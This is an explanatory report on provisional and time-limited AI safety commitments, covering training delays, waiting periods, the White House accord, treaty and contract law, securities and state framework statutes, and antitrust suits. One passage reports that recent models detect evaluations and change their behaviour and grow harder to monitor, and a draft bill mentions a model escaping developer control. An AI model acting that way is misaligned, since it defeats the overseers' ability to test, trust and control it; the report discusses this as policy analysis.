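# Provisional and time-limited commitments in AI deployment agreements

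## What makes a commitment provisional, and who is making them

A provisional or time-limited commitment in AI is a promise of restraint that its maker does not expect to keep permanently in the same form. Governments and AI companies have made many since 2023. They have delayed training, set waiting periods, accepted outside checks until legislatures pass firmer rules, and signed non-binding accords that may or may not become law. "Commitment" here covers any public or written undertaking to do or not do something, whether or not a court could enforce it. A "developer" is a private company that trains or releases advanced AI models.

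### What "provisional" can mean

People use the word for situations that have little to do with one another.

A commitment is provisional in the strict sense when the parties act on it before the final rules exist and intend a later treaty, statute or standard to replace it. When seven AI companies made safety pledges to the White House in July 2023, the administration was already preparing an executive order, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text from September 2026, also allows for its steps to be made law later.

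A commitment may instead be time-limited, ending on a stated date or when a stated condition is met, unless the parties extend it. On 30 November 2026 the developer Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The Associated Press, in a story carried by WPXI, reported that the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

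Some dates in a commitment are deadlines for a task rather than end dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists two deadlines for setting up auditors and committees, 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, which the companies behind the White House accord accepted on 3 December. The accord continues after both. A fixed period can also repeat under a practice that has no stated end. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before it uses that model in research on more capable successors, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes.

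A decision can also be provisional. In a suspended decision, a developer neither goes ahead with training or releasing a model nor abandons the plan, and it need not set a date. One example is OpenAI's September 2026 halt to the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, listed among the incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* attributes a similar pause on general releases to Anthropic, but the AP story about the same announcement mentions only the training delay.

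The senses can overlap. Anthropic's delay has a minimum length, and it also leaves the decision to train in place. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents its measures as first steps, "which we hope to formalize over time", towards a law that nobody has passed. The delay is therefore "provisional" in three senses, and someone who learns only that it is temporary would still need to ask what would replace it, when it stops, and who can restart the training.

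### Whether it binds is a separate question

A provisional commitment can be legally binding, even if it lasts only two weeks. A commitment binds in law when breaking it has a legal consequence, regardless of how long it lasts or what comes after it. A non-binding instrument is a text between parties who do not intend it to create legal duties, and it can be permanent.

A waiting period can be a voluntary commitment or a legal requirement. Anthropic's 14-day period is voluntary. The law Amodei wants would make every frontier developer wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next ones, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes this proposal and reports that Amodei presents his own company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

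The other senses come apart from legal force in the same way:

- *Starting early.* The US executive order of October 2023 required companies to disclose large training runs. It arrived in a year when Congress had not voted on significant AI legislation, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* observed, and it was law for the companies it covered. The White House pledges of that July also came ahead of legislation, and they were not law for anyone.
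- *Ending.* A statute with a sunset clause, meaning a clause that repeals it on a set date, binds fully until that date. Sixteen developers, by contrast, promised in Seoul in May 2024 not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. That pledge, the subject of ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, has no expiry date and no legal force.
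- *Holding a decision open.* A court can order a company to keep a product off the market until trial. A company can also simply decide to wait, and then it can decide to stop waiting.

The signatories of the White House accord seem to have recognized the distinction. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, they called the accord's controls critical whether or not such controls ever become mandatory.

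### Why promises about AI tend to be temporary

Commitments are provisional partly because AI is changing quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts the pace of political institutions with that of AI models, which in four years went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. More recently, METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, looked at Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports.

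At that rate, a rule and the measure of capability it relies on can both become outdated while officials are still drafting the rule. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws in several jurisdictions judged a model's capability by the scale of its pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from a mass of data. Developers were by then also getting gains from letting models "reason" for longer at the time of use, which the size of the training run does not reflect. Pretraining still matters (it is the stage that Anthropic has delayed), but its scale is still an incomplete measure of capability. An expiry date makes the parties re-examine their measure. However, a short cap can lapse just before the models that worried its drafters arrive, a drawback that advocates of expiry dates mention less often.

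A developer or regulator that cannot show whether a model is safe or dangerous also has a reason to wait rather than approve or ban it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and argues that full access to a model's weights (its learned numerical settings) and training logs does not solve the problem. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

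A delay helps only if the missing evidence can emerge during it. Amodei thinks it now can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about misbehaviour, whereas current models offer a great deal to study. The blogger thezvi is not persuaded in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In his view, Amodei has to assume that good operations and moderate caution will reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and asserts this more than he argues for it. If thezvi is right, a delay of six weeks or six months may leave the important questions unanswered.

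Rivalry also matters, and probably explains why the periods are so short. Amodei estimates that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so he considers even six weeks substantial. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 and has since cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* relays OpenAI's argument that a developer that slows down on its own cannot tell whether the others are doing the same. A short commitment limits how much that developer can lose if they are not.

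### The parties

States can legislate at home and make agreements with one another, but on AI they have mostly made declarations. Some 60 countries signed a non-binding declaration in Paris in February 2025, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign (eWeek, *US and UK Decline ‘Inclusive and Sustainable’ Paris AI Summit Declaration*). States also make arrangements with companies. Under a voluntary framework of August 2026, developers may give the US government certain models for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration does not plan to publish the text. A coalition has since called for its release, arguing that Congress needs to see it while working on legislation (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

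Developers make most of the promises. Many publish a safety framework, a policy that states at which levels of risk the company will add safeguards or stop. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and describes voluntary company commitments as both the one in operation for the most capable systems and the weakest design. A voluntary text covers only those who sign it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting on the September accord but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

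Evaluators test models or check what developers do. Some are nonprofits, like METR, and some are public bodies, like the UK's AI Security Institute. Evaluators usually don't promise restraint themselves, but if a commitment ends when a condition is met, somebody has to check whether it has been met. Recent texts give little detail about who would do this. The White House accord provides for outside auditors but does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's 30 November proposal for limits on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, does not identify a verifier.

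The table below gives the main cases up to December 2026. They include the eight companies that joined the White House pledges later in 2023. *White House Secures A.I. Safeguard Agreements From Eight Additional Tech Companies* (Saenz) covers those pledges. The "Binding?" column records only whether each text or announcement was meant to be binding. It is harder to tell whether some other body of law could apply to a company that breaks its commitment.

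| Date | Who | What | How long | Binding? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven developers | Safety pledges for future frontier models | No end date | No | Center for AI Safety |
| Sept 2023 | Eight more companies | Voluntary AI pledges | While fuller regulation was in preparation | No | Saenz |
| Oct 2023 | US president | Order to disclose large training runs | Until revocation in January 2025 | Yes | Center for AI Safety |
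| May 2024 | 16 developers | No development or deployment if risks stay too high | No end date | No | ETCentric |
| Feb 2025 | About 60 countries | Paris declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI | No end date | No | eWeek |
| Aug 2026 | US government, leading developers | Government review before release | Up to 30 days per model | No | Nolan |
| Sept 2026 | Anthropic | Employee-like access for outside evaluators | Ongoing | No | Amodei |
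| Sept 2026 | OpenAI | Pause in training and testing its most capable models | No date given | No | Anews |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI | Halt to the GPT-6.1 Astra rollout | No date given | No | KTVU |
| Sept 2026 | US president, six companies | White House accord on controls and audits | No end date; may become law | No | AP |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Delay in pretraining its next model | At least six weeks | No | WPXI |
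| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Wait before using a new model to improve successors | 14 days per model | No | Business Standard |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Pause on general release of new advanced models | No date given | No | Scripps News |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI | Proposed limits on superintelligence | Limits rise as safeguards improve | Proposal only | NDTV Profit |
| Dec 2026 | Accord signatories | Dates for auditors, controls and board committees | 31 Dec 2026 and 31 Jan 2027 | No | CNA |

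### An invented agreement

Real texts are messy, and several are not public, so a simple example is easier to draft from. **The following agreement and its parties are invented.**

- States A and B cap single training runs at 10^27 operations.
- The cap applies for 12 months from 1 March 2027. On the ordinary way of counting, its last day is 29 February 2028.
- A and B are negotiating a permanent treaty and intend it to replace the cap.
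- Developer X, in State A, and developer Y, in State B, sign a parallel pledge to respect the same limit over the same 12 months.
- X had planned a larger run. It puts that run on hold without cancelling it.

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. In a training run, a developer repeatedly feeds data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* summarises an interview in which Amodei explained that pretraining alone can take months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, and that fine-tuning and safety tests come after it. A and B will have to write down whether fine-tuning counts towards the cap.

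The cap of 10^27 operations is a total for the whole run, not a rate per second. If one chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, 100,000 such chips would reach the cap in about 116 days. The 2023 US executive order set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, a tenth of the cap.

A compute cap is an indirect capability limit, a ceiling on what a model may be able to do, because it uses the number of operations in a training run as a stand-in for the model's abilities. A and B can estimate the operations before a run begins, but they cannot estimate the finished model's abilities. The stand-in has the weakness that Caputo identified, and Amodei would prefer thresholds on capability itself to caps on computing power. The invented cap also applies to each run separately, so X could complete three runs of 9 × 10^26 operations during the 12 months, 2.7 × 10^27 in all, and still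 keep its pledge.

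## What can hold a state to its word, and what can hold a developer

Suppose States A and B and developers X and Y all promise to respect the same cap on the size of training runs for the same 12 months. If State A allows a larger run, State B may be able to claim that A has broken international law. If developer X starts one, State B has no such claim against X. Whether anyone else has a legal claim against X will depend on where X operates, who has paid it and for what, and what it has told its customers, investors and regulators.

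### How a treaty binds a state

The main rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A joint statement can therefore be a treaty if the states meant it to create legal duties, and a text titled "accord" may not be one. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the signed minutes of a meeting were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's foreign minister insisted he had never intended to make one.

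Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith, whether it sets a 12-month cap or a permanent one. Article 27 bars a party from citing its domestic law to justify not performing. The United States has never ratified the Convention, but it accepts many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

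Under Article 27, a government can be liable for breaking a treaty even if it lacks the domestic legal power to comply. In 2004 the ICJ ruled that the United States had to reconsider the cases of a group of Mexican prisoners whom it had not told of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, but the US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that neither the ruling nor the president's memorandum was enforceable law in Texas, because Congress had passed no statute to give the ruling effect. Texas executed José Medellín that August, and the ICJ later found that the United States had breached an order to prevent the execution. A president who signs a training cap could face the same problem.

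Enforcement between states is also weak. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China accepts it for disputes in general, so a treaty between them would need its own disputes clause. Without one, the injured state can protest, demand reparation or suspend its own performance. For State B, suspending performance means lifting its own cap, which the agreement was meant to prevent.

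### Why a state has to legislate for its developers

States and international organisations such as the UN can make treaties, but companies cannot. The ICJ considered this in the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co.* case (1952), after Iran had nationalised its oil industry. The United Kingdom argued that the company's 1933 concession, which the League of Nations had helped to broker, was also a treaty between the two governments. The court treated it only as a contract between a government and a foreign corporation. So X would not become a party to a treaty by signing the A–B agreement below State A. A state and a company can make a binding agreement, but it is a contract, usually governed by national law.

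International law doesn't normally treat a private company's conduct as the state's own, either. If X exceeds the cap, whether A has broken its word depends on what A promised:

- If A promised only that its own agencies would not exceed the cap, X's run is no breach.
- If A promised to take reasonable steps to stop others, B has to show that the steps were inadequate.
- If A promised that nobody under its jurisdiction would exceed the cap, X's run puts A in breach immediately.

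To keep any of the wider promises, A needs legal power over X. The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) explicitly requires each party to prohibit people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing what the treaty forbids, and to pass criminal laws to that effect. A and B would need something similar, along with an agency that can inspect computing records and a penalty large enough to deter violations. If A's legislature takes the first nine months of the term to pass the statute, the cap will bind X only for the last three.

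### When a president's statement is enough

A state can also bind itself without an agreement. The leading authority is the *Nuclear Tests* litigation, which Australia and New Zealand brought against France in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the case was pending, French officials, including President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing at a press conference, announced that the 1974 round of atmospheric tests would be the last. The ICJ decided in December 1974 that these statements had created a legal obligation because France had made them publicly and, in the court's view, with the intention of being bound. Nobody had to accept them, give anything in return or reply. The court also held that France could not be taken to have kept "an arbitrary power of reconsideration".

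The 1974 judgment was far-reaching, and critics have long doubted that France intended to be bound. Later rulings have limited its reach. In 1975 Mali's president told a journalist that his government would accept a mediation commission's ruling on its border even if the line ran through the capital. An ICJ chamber held in 1986 that this was not binding, partly because Mali and its neighbour could simply have signed an agreement. New Zealand returned to the court in 1995, when France was about to resume underground testing. The judges dismissed the request because the 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests. Similarly, a state that promises not to "train" above a limit might avoid its commitment by fine-tuning an existing model.

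The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out guiding principles on such declarations in 2006. They are not a treaty, but they are the best short checklist available:

- The speaker needs authority. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have it automatically, and other officials may have it within their own field.
- The declaration must be public and show a will to be bound. It can be spoken or written.
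- It creates obligations only if its terms are clear and specific, and any doubt favours the narrower reading.
- The state cannot revoke it arbitrarily. What matters is any wording on revocation, how far others have relied on the promise, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

Suppose State A's president announces on television that no company in A will train a model using more than 10^27 operations before 1 March 2028, and tells State B that it can plan on that basis. That statement would have a fair chance of binding A. President Trump's remarks about the September 2026 White House accord are unlikely to bind the United States. He called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of self-policing, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, so a foreign government would struggle to argue that he was accepting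 a legal duty towards it.

### Developers: promises to customers and business partners

No single body of law covers developers' promises of restraint. A complainant has to find a legal route that fits, and most were created for other purposes.

Contract is the most familiar way to hold a developer to its word. In the United States it generally requires an offer, an acceptance, reasonably definite terms and "consideration", meaning that each side gives or promises something. A recent case shows how contract can help customers who have paid and can point to a specific number. Two subscribers sued Anthropic over its "5x or 20x more usage" advertising for its Claude Max plans. They say the multiple applied to each five-hour session, while weekly caps kept total use well below it. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge let claims for breach of contract, deceptive advertising and negligent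 misrepresentation go ahead, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*. The ruling means only that the claims are plausible.

A public pledge to delay training usually lacks two things a contract needs: a counterparty and something given in return. Even someone who could prove a contract would have to show a loss to recover much, and it is hard to say what a member of the public loses when a training run starts three weeks early. X and Y's pledge is more likely to count as a contract, since each gives its promise in return for the other's. But the pledge might break competition law, in which case courts wouldn't enforce it.

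The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can act against deceptive commercial practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act, even where there is no contract. Under its 1983 policy statement, it looks for a claim or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that matters to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. The agency has used this power for years against companies that broke their own published privacy policies, and it has been suggested that it could enforce the September accord on the same basis. Six companies agreed to safety controls in front of the press, and customers may choose an AI product partly because of that.

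That is legally plausible if a signatory claims to have a control it lacks. It is less plausible if a company has only endorsed a good idea and then done nothing. The remedy is a more serious problem. In a first case the FTC usually obtains an order to stop misrepresenting the company's conduct, and large penalties follow only if the company breaks that order. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the agency also cannot use its main route into federal court to recover consumers' money. Facebook paid $5 billion over broken privacy promises in 2019, but for violating a 2012 order, and a six-week training delay would be over long before a penalty on that timescale.

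### Developers: promises to investors

Securities law punishes material misstatements to people who buy or sell a company's shares or other securities. An investor who sues under the SEC's Rule 10b-5 must show, among other things, that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the misstatement caused a loss. The rule covers private companies too. The standard is stricter for the documents a company uses to first offer shares to the public. The company can be liable for a material error in them without proof of bad intent, and the statutory protection for forecasts does not apply. This will matter for Anthropic, whose planned share offering could value it at about $1.4 trillion, according to *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* in Tom's Guide.

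Investors cannot win a lawsuit over every ideal a company fails to meet, though. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned over breaches of an ethics code that he had publicly promoted. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the code was aspirational and that publishing it was not a promise that everyone would comply. Courts could treat a safety framework written in general terms the same way. A developer takes a much greater risk if it wrongly states "We completed the cyber evaluation before release" than if it falls short of a general statement such as "we are committed to responsible release".

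The duty under securities law is also a duty to be accurate. A developer that says it will wait until January, then changes its mind and promptly tells its investors, has probably complied, and the investors may even welcome the change.

### Statutes that give a published policy legal force

Recent state laws on safety frameworks come closest to holding a developer to its word. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer is large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. If a large developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer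 manages it, except reasonable statements made in good faith. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, is similar and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois SB 315 also attaches duties to published frameworks.

These laws let the company choose much of what it will owe. Once it writes a waiting period into its framework, that period is enforceable even if there is no counterparty or deceived customer. One obvious weakness is that a Californian developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it may be able to escape a pause by amending the framework. Another is that the penalty is small, since one million dollars is less than a millionth of the valuation that Anthropic hopes for.

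Congress could also narrow this route. Anthropic has shared with lawmakers a draft federal bill that would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The federal government could halt a model only if the Department of Commerce persuaded a judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has since said the company will revise the text to give states a clearer role. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026)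 says it is still unclear what form any federal AI effort would take and that states may move faster.

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks (those large enough to affect the whole EU market). Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, require risk reduction, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 is especially useful for anyone drafting a provisional commitment. It allows the Commission to open a structured dialogue with a provider before ordering a measure. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and then hold the company to terms it proposed itself. The Act's duties depend on placing a model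 on the EU market, so it is less certain that they apply to a model a developer keeps for internal research.

Written controls may also hold a developer to its word indirectly. On 3 December 2026, the US Department of Justice (DOJ) issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' AI compliance programmes, emphasising monitoring and independent testing. The guidance creates no new offence (STL.News, *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk*, 2026), but a developer that ignored its own controls would find it harder to ask a prosecutor for leniency.

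### What an enforceable agreement looks like

The US government can write enforceable agreements with companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. Where it finds a risk that the parties can manage, it may negotiate an agreement with them instead of recommending that the president block the deal. By law, such an agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A writer whose team negotiated these agreements sets out the tests in Homeland Security News Wire and concludes that the September accord compels nothing. The accord also leaves unchanged the companies' commercial incentive to keep testing frontier capabilities.

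Better wording alone would not close the gap. CFIUS can withhold clearance for a company's transaction, so the company accepts duties in exchange for it. Agreements often provide for security officers, outside monitors and audits at the company's expense, and the government can fine a company that breaks them. T-Mobile paid $60 million in 2024 for violating the agreement that had allowed its merger with Sprint, after it failed to prevent and promptly report unauthorised access to sensitive data.

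The United States requires no equivalent approval for training a frontier model. A government that wanted CFIUS-style commitments from developers would first need something to withhold, such as a licence to train, access to federal contracts or permission to export. State A could do this with a fairly short statute that requires a permit for any training run above 10^26 operations and attaches conditions to the permit. X's pledge would then become one of those conditions, and X could lose its permission to train if it broke the pledge.

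| Commitment | Who can make it | Governing law | Who can complain | Usual remedy | How to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States and international organisations | International law | The other parties | Reparation or suspension; a court only if the parties have accepted one | Under its terms, or with all parties' consent |
| Unilateral declaration | A state, through an authorised official | International law | States to which the duty is owed | As for a treaty | Not arbitrarily |
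| Contract | A developer (or a state agency) | Usually national law | The other party | Damages, sometimes an order to perform | Under its terms, or by agreement |
| Public claim to customers | A developer | FTC Act, state consumer law | FTC, state attorneys general, some customers | Order to stop; penalties for breaking the order | Change the claim and the conduct openly |
| Statement to investors | A developer and its executives | Securities law | SEC, investors | Damages, penalties | Disclose the change |
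| Published safety framework | A large developer | SB 53 and similar state laws | In California, the attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Publish a new version with reasons |
| Risk commitment under the EU AI Act | A provider of a model with systemic risk | EU law | European Commission | Restriction, recall, fines | Needs a new decision by the Commission |
| CFIUS agreement | Parties to a reviewed transaction | US federal law | US government | Fines, or a reopened review | With the government's consent |

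### The risk that only developers run

Two developers that agree to slow down AI training may break competition law just by making the agreement, whether or not they keep it, but no competition authority can sue two states for agreeing to the same thing.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds almost automatically, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by weighing their effects on competition. A joint slowdown resembles a limit on output, but its purpose is unusual and no court has classified one.

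A safety motive will not necessarily protect an agreement between developers from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because the rule of reason does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. The case is awkward for developers because the public argument for pacing is roughly that competition has become dangerous.

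Four subscribers to AI services made that argument in court within a week of Amodei's September essay, filing *Buist v. Anthropic* in the Northern District of California on 18 September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on press reports and the executives' own statements, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They want triple damages and an injunction on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide, because they say subscriptions lose value if the models improve more slowly. The plaintiffs acknowledge that AI may pose safety risks, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology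 Q3 2026 Update* (2026), but they object to competitors settling the matter among themselves.

Amodei had foreseen the problem. His essay asked the government to mediate "or at least enable" talks between developers and to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). A day later, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed several weeks of work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Stan explains that the plaintiffs use this sequence as evidence of intent, arguing that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that they carried on without one. That may be unfair to a company that asked an honest legal question in public, but it is still a good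 reason to ask such questions through counsel.

The case is at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to leave the joint action and take its part to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let the company separate itself, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). That ruling does not settle whether an agreement existed or whether one would be unlawful. The plaintiffs may well struggle to prove an agreement, because several executives can praise the same essay without agreeing to do anything.

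Developers can also be sued for moving too fast. In November, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in a California state court. According to Tom's Guide, they claim that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's property, including computer systems, in breach of the state's unfair competition law. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models. Such an order would give the companies a much safer reason to slow down than an agreement among themselves would.

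### Is there an antitrust waiver?

No antitrust exemption covers a joint slowdown. The *Buist* plaintiffs state that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency ordered the companies to act as they did. Companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Gold (2026) reported an attempt in the Senate in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. In mid-November, antitrust specialists were still debating whether there should be one.

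Officials have mostly been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, suspects that combining one with regulation would protect the largest companies from new rivals, which he calls "moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who leads the DOJ's antitrust work, thinks existing law leaves room for safety cooperation and has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects these statements and notes that the DOJ is reportedly considering guidance. One model for this is a 2014 policy statement in which the DOJ and FTC reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyber threats.

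Congress can pass an antitrust exemption that courts must apply. An agency can issue guidance on how it intends to use its own powers, or the DOJ can answer a company's specific proposal in a "business review letter". Courts may find either persuasive, but neither prevents a private suit such as *Buist*. Mondaq also doubts that the cybersecurity approach would cover a slowdown. Information about an AI model's vulnerabilities or a recent incident is close to what the 2014 statement covered, but release dates, training budgets and the pace of development are the kind of strategic information it left out.

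Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also reject an exemption but would welcome guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and quotes its respondents without naming them, so this is a rough indication of opinion at best. One respondent warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because an agency can withdraw it when the technology changes, whereas a statute may stay in force after it becomes obsolete. That is an argument for provisional rules, but a provisional waiver would offer little reassurance to a company facing a claim for triple damages after the waiver had lapsed.

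Until someone provides better legal protection, X and Y are probably safest if they avoid agreeing with each other at all. Each can decide alone to stay under the cap. They can also jointly lobby for a law that imposes it, since US antitrust law generally protects petitions to government. They should be careful with the clause "we will pause if our competitors do", which makes a pause commercially bearable but also reads like an invitation to collude.

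### Can a chief executive's essay bind a company?

Amodei's commitments resemble France's in some ways. He leads his company, published them to the world, and gave some of them durations about as specific as anything Giscard d'Estaing announced. If Anthropic were a state, another state could argue that they were binding.

National law requires more, however. A public promise can become a contract if it invites people to do something and they do it. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co* (1893), an English company advertised £100 to anyone who used its remedy as directed and still caught influenza, and said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show it was serious. Mrs Carlill used the remedy, caught influenza and won her case. In his essays, Amodei does not ask the reader to do anything in return for a delay. American courts will sometimes enforce a promise without a bargain if somebody reasonably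 relied on it and was worse off as a result. The most obvious claimant would be a rival that slowed its own training because Anthropic had promised to slow down too, but its claim would rest on facts that could be used in an antitrust case against it.

Intention to be bound is also a problem, since Amodei calls the measures experiments. Cimino said in the autumn that some ideas, including those in the essay on pacing, are so new that the company is still working out whether they can become policy language at all. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes the statement and harshly criticizes it. Even under the more generous rules for states, a tribunal that had read those words would hesitate to find an intention to be bound.

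The essay alone therefore can't hold its author to a promise, but it can still create liability. In August 2018, Elon Musk posted that he was considering taking Tesla private and had "funding secured". The SEC charged him with misleading investors, and he and Tesla settled for $20 million each, but he remained free to drop the plan. An essay that promised a delay its author had already decided to ignore could be actionable in much the same way, under securities law or under SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

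A company can fairly easily arrange to be held to its promise. If Anthropic put the 14-day wait into its published framework, California's attorney general could seek a penalty the first time the company used a new model on day 10. The company could still amend the framework, but it would have to publish the change and give its reasons.

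## Choosing words that bind or only describe

A drafter signals a duty mainly through the verb. If State A "shall prohibit" training runs above a certain size, it owes State B that prohibition. If State A "believes that developers should avoid" such runs, it has only reported an opinion, and it complies as long as it holds that opinion. The second wording is a descriptive clause, which reports beliefs, aims or definitions and creates no duty by itself.

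### Verbs and other signals

On the last day of the Paris climate talks in December 2015, American negotiators noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. They had expected "should". "Shall" would have created a new legal duty, which might have required approval from a hostile Senate. The secretariat read out the change to "should" as a technical correction, and nearly 200 countries adopted the text.

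The Paris Agreement is a treaty that mixes binding wording with wording that only describes. Under Article 4.2, each party "shall" prepare and communicate successive climate targets that it "intends to achieve". A country therefore breaks the agreement if it files no target, but not if it misses a target it has filed. An AI agreement could similarly require each party to publish a training limit but say only that the party intends to stay under it.

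British government guidance has separate vocabularies for treaties and for memoranda of understanding, which the UK treats as non-binding. The main pairs are roughly these:

| | Treaty | Non-binding memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Main verb | shall | will |
| Who has signed | Parties | Participants |
| What they have done | agreed, undertaken | decided, accepted |
| What they owe | obligations | commitments |
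| When it starts | enters into force | comes into effect |

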